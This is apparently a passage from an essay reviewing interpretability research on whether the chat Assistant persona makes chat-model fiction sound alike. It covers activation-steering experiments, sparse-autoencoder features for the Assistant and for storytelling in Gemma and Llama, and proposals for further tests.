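If the Assistant persona were suppressing a range of voices, steering the model away from it might release them. Lu and colleagues tried this steering with 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. They chose these roles because an unsteered model often accepts them while still calling itself an AI. They asked the model questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

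Moderate steering made the models take on the roles more fully. Qwen usually wrote as a human and invented a life story to go with the job. Its economist came from São Paulo, and its mentor grew up in a small Alabama town where the air smelled of magnolia. Gemma more often wrote as nonhuman speakers, and Llama wrote as humans and nonhumans about equally often. A writer could use these speakers because they have more of a past and a point of view than the Assistant.

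Strong steering gave Llama and Gemma a single theatrical, mystical manner. Anthropic reports that such prose appeared "regardless of the prompt". A Llama researcher became "a weaver of threads, a seeker of truth", and a Llama planner wove "the tapestry of tomorrow". In the paper's appendix, "tapestry" occurs in seven of the ten steered samples from these two models and in none of the unsteered answers beside them. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o also overuses the word, among others.

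Other habits of chat-model fiction appear in the steered samples too. Gemma's judge declares, "I see not the man, but the deed", the kind of contrast critics complain about. Qwen's nutritionist is called Dr. Elara Quinn, and Elara was also the name of the vanishing woman in the stories Zhang and colleagues got from an ordinary prompt. If ornate metaphors, emphatic contrasts and stock names belonged to the Assistant's character, steering away from it should have made them rarer.

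This evidence is limited to selected samples, which are answers about identity rather than stories. The axis also runs from the Assistant towards the average of all the other roles, many of them fantastical, so a mystical manner may partly reflect the list of roles. Strong steering can also push activations outside their normal range. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* uses a search to set the strength for each input, because one fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and produce degenerate text for others.

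We also shouldn't expect variety from this kind of steering, because it moves every narrator by the same amount along the axis. If three narrators lie at 2, 3 and 5, subtracting 4 moves them to −2, −1 and 1, and the distances between them stay the same. Later layers may then stretch or compress those distances.

A better test would be to limit how far a model's activations can move toward the Assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues developed a method that keeps models close to the Assistant by changing activations only when they fall below a set point on the axis, and they note that the reverse version would impose a maximum. This would keep a model from settling at the Assistant end when it writes a story, without pushing every narrator in the same direction. Researchers could then measure whether the stories became more varied in style.

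They could also compare the axis with a direction based on fiction. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) derives a "creativity direction" from 50 pairs of creative and standard short-story prompts, without reference to the Assistant. If this direction pointed away from the Assistant, being creative and leaving the character would be closely related inside the network. If the two directions were unrelated, the Assistant would be a less likely cause of dull fiction.

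### The Assistant in role-play and in stories

Danilov and colleagues studied storytelling more directly. They used Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter chat model, and sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features each at the 9th, 17th and 22nd of its 34 layers. In 7,500 of their 42,500 samples, the model answered as the Assistant; in 30,000, it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy; and in 5,000, it wrote a story on request. The users' messages and the stories were full of emotion, which they expected to bring out differences between speakers. Each output was 50 tokens long.

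The researchers looked for features active at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, or on the words "you" and "I". After filtering, 108 features remained at the early layer, 225 at the middle and 196 at the late. They steered with each feature in both directions on 12 test prompts, and another model described the effects. Fifteen features brought out the Assistant. Some made a character talk about being an AI, some added habits such as offering help, and others replaced the performance with commentary on it.

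The table shows the average share of these features' activity in each setting. The figure for assigned characters is an average over the four. A feature that was equally active for the Assistant, each of the four characters and the stories would score 17% in each.

| Layer | Assistant | Assigned character | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26% | 12% | 27% |
| Middle | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Late | 47% | 15% | 0% |

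Much of the Assistant stayed active when the model wrote as an assigned character. A feature for comforting and validating the user was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every character, including the dog. A feature for being Gemma, Google's model, was active in 28% of the dog's samples and 68% of the robot's. This could help explain why persona prompts often change a model's manner more than its advice. The comforting feature isn't necessarily specific to the Assistant, though, because a kind teacher would also comfort an upset student.

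In stories, two of the four features that produce commentary account for most of the 27% at the early layer. One of them was active at the start of every requested story and in none of the other samples. Amplifying it made the model describe how to write a story or play a character instead of doing either. For example, one prompt told the model that it was Lyra, an elven archivist, and asked about her. Without steering, the model replied as Lyra, who adjusted her spectacles and greeted the visitor. With steering, it proposed to examine "the true nature of Lyra's personality and intellect". Three of the four commentary features could return the model to the Assistant persona even after a character had started talking.

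These results could mean that the Assistant receives the request and then a storyteller takes over. But the researchers steered with twice each feature's peak activation, which can cause effects that normal activity doesn't. Stories don't usually begin with a discussion of how to write them, so in normal use the feature may only indicate that a story is about to start.

The zeros at the later layers are based on only a few features. None of the six features with published figures for stories was active in more than 2% of the stories. A smaller analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, using independently trained autoencoders, gave a similar result. Its features for the Assistant's nature and traits were active in an average of 74% of the Assistant's samples and 56% of the assigned characters' samples, but in at most 0.1% of the stories.

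### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues use the name Immersive Simulation Mode for a state in which the model writes from inside a character or story. In Gemma, they link it to two early-layer features. One acts as a switch at the start of a performance, and the other stays active through stretches of a character's speech. In Llama, they found one feature with a similar role. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active.

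| Feature | Assistant | Assigned characters | Requested story | Continuation of a story opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, start of performance | 7.7% | 91–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma, character's speech | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% | 85.8% |

The figure for the speech feature was lowest, at 45%, for the English teacher, whose manner was also the most like the Assistant's. Gemma sometimes entered the mode in its own replies when users were stressed, angry or playful. In one reply to a playful user, it described adjusting its "digital spectacles".

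Amplifying the two Gemma features made the writing more literary, with more poetic devices and deeper characters. Suppressing them made the writing simpler, often added an introduction from the Assistant, and made the text read like the Assistant's attempt at a story. More generally, 92 features made the model's prose more vivid, and suppressing 11 of them brought back the Assistant's commentary or manner.

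In one test, the researchers asked for a story about the last robot on an abandoned space station. The unsteered model wrote in the third person about a robot called Unit 734. When they amplified the switch feature, the model wrote in the first person as Unit 734. When they suppressed it, the model began "Okay, here's a short story" and wrote about Unit 734 in the third person. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that a model can stop writing in the Assistant's manner and still use the same stock material.

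The mode may also explain the ornate metaphors, which don't suit a helpful explainer. In these models, the prose becomes more ornate when the mode is strong and returns to a plain, explanatory manner when it is weak. The ornament may therefore belong to a general storytelling state that most requests for fiction activate. Danilov and colleagues didn't test a base model, so it isn't clear whether this state came from pretraining or post-training shaped it.

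### If the Assistant is absent from the story

Taken at face value, the feature study is evidence against the idea that chat-model stories sound alike because the Assistant narrates them. The similarity would then have to come from decisions made before the story begins or from the storytelling state itself. Training could have given the model one dependable storyteller, as the "router" view allows, or rewarded the same kind of prose whichever character narrated.

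The Assistant could still be the implied author. Most of the missing features involve comforting a user, offering help or being an AI, and the model has little reason to use them in a story. The Assistant may still affect which stories the model tells and how they end, as a nurse's work may affect the novels she writes. Its influence might be strongest just before the first word, where the commentary feature is active. This is more plausible because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models largely settle on a topic before they start to answer.

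To find what distinguishes the settings, the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all of them. They would therefore have discarded a feature for tidy prose that affected the Assistant, the dog and every story alike. The optimization explanation predicts this kind of general habit, so the study can't rule that explanation out. The study also found no feature that imposed only the Assistant's style of speech and left everything else intact.

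The samples end after 50 tokens, when a narrator has barely introduced the setting, so they can't show what happens later in a story. Chat models write unusually tidy endings, according to both critics and measurements, and the Assistant's features could return there.

The results also may not apply to the chat models most people use. The feature study covers models with four and eight billion parameters, and the role maps cover models with up to 70 billion. None of them reasoned before answering in these experiments, since Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Size can matter. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models are more confident when processing their own text, and that this effect depends on model size. Sofroniew and colleagues studied a much larger model, but they looked at emotions rather than voices. They found that its emotion representations don't stay attached to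 any one character, including the Assistant. If the same is true of style, a large model may have no separate set of Assistant features that researchers could switch off to recover other voices.

A stronger test would be to give a large base model and its chat version the same story openings, written by people, and record both networks' activations until the stories end. If the chat model's stories varied less in style than the base model's even where its Assistant features were inactive, the cause would probably be a change in how it tells stories. The Assistant persona would be the more likely cause if the range of styles narrowed as those features became more active and widened when they were capped.
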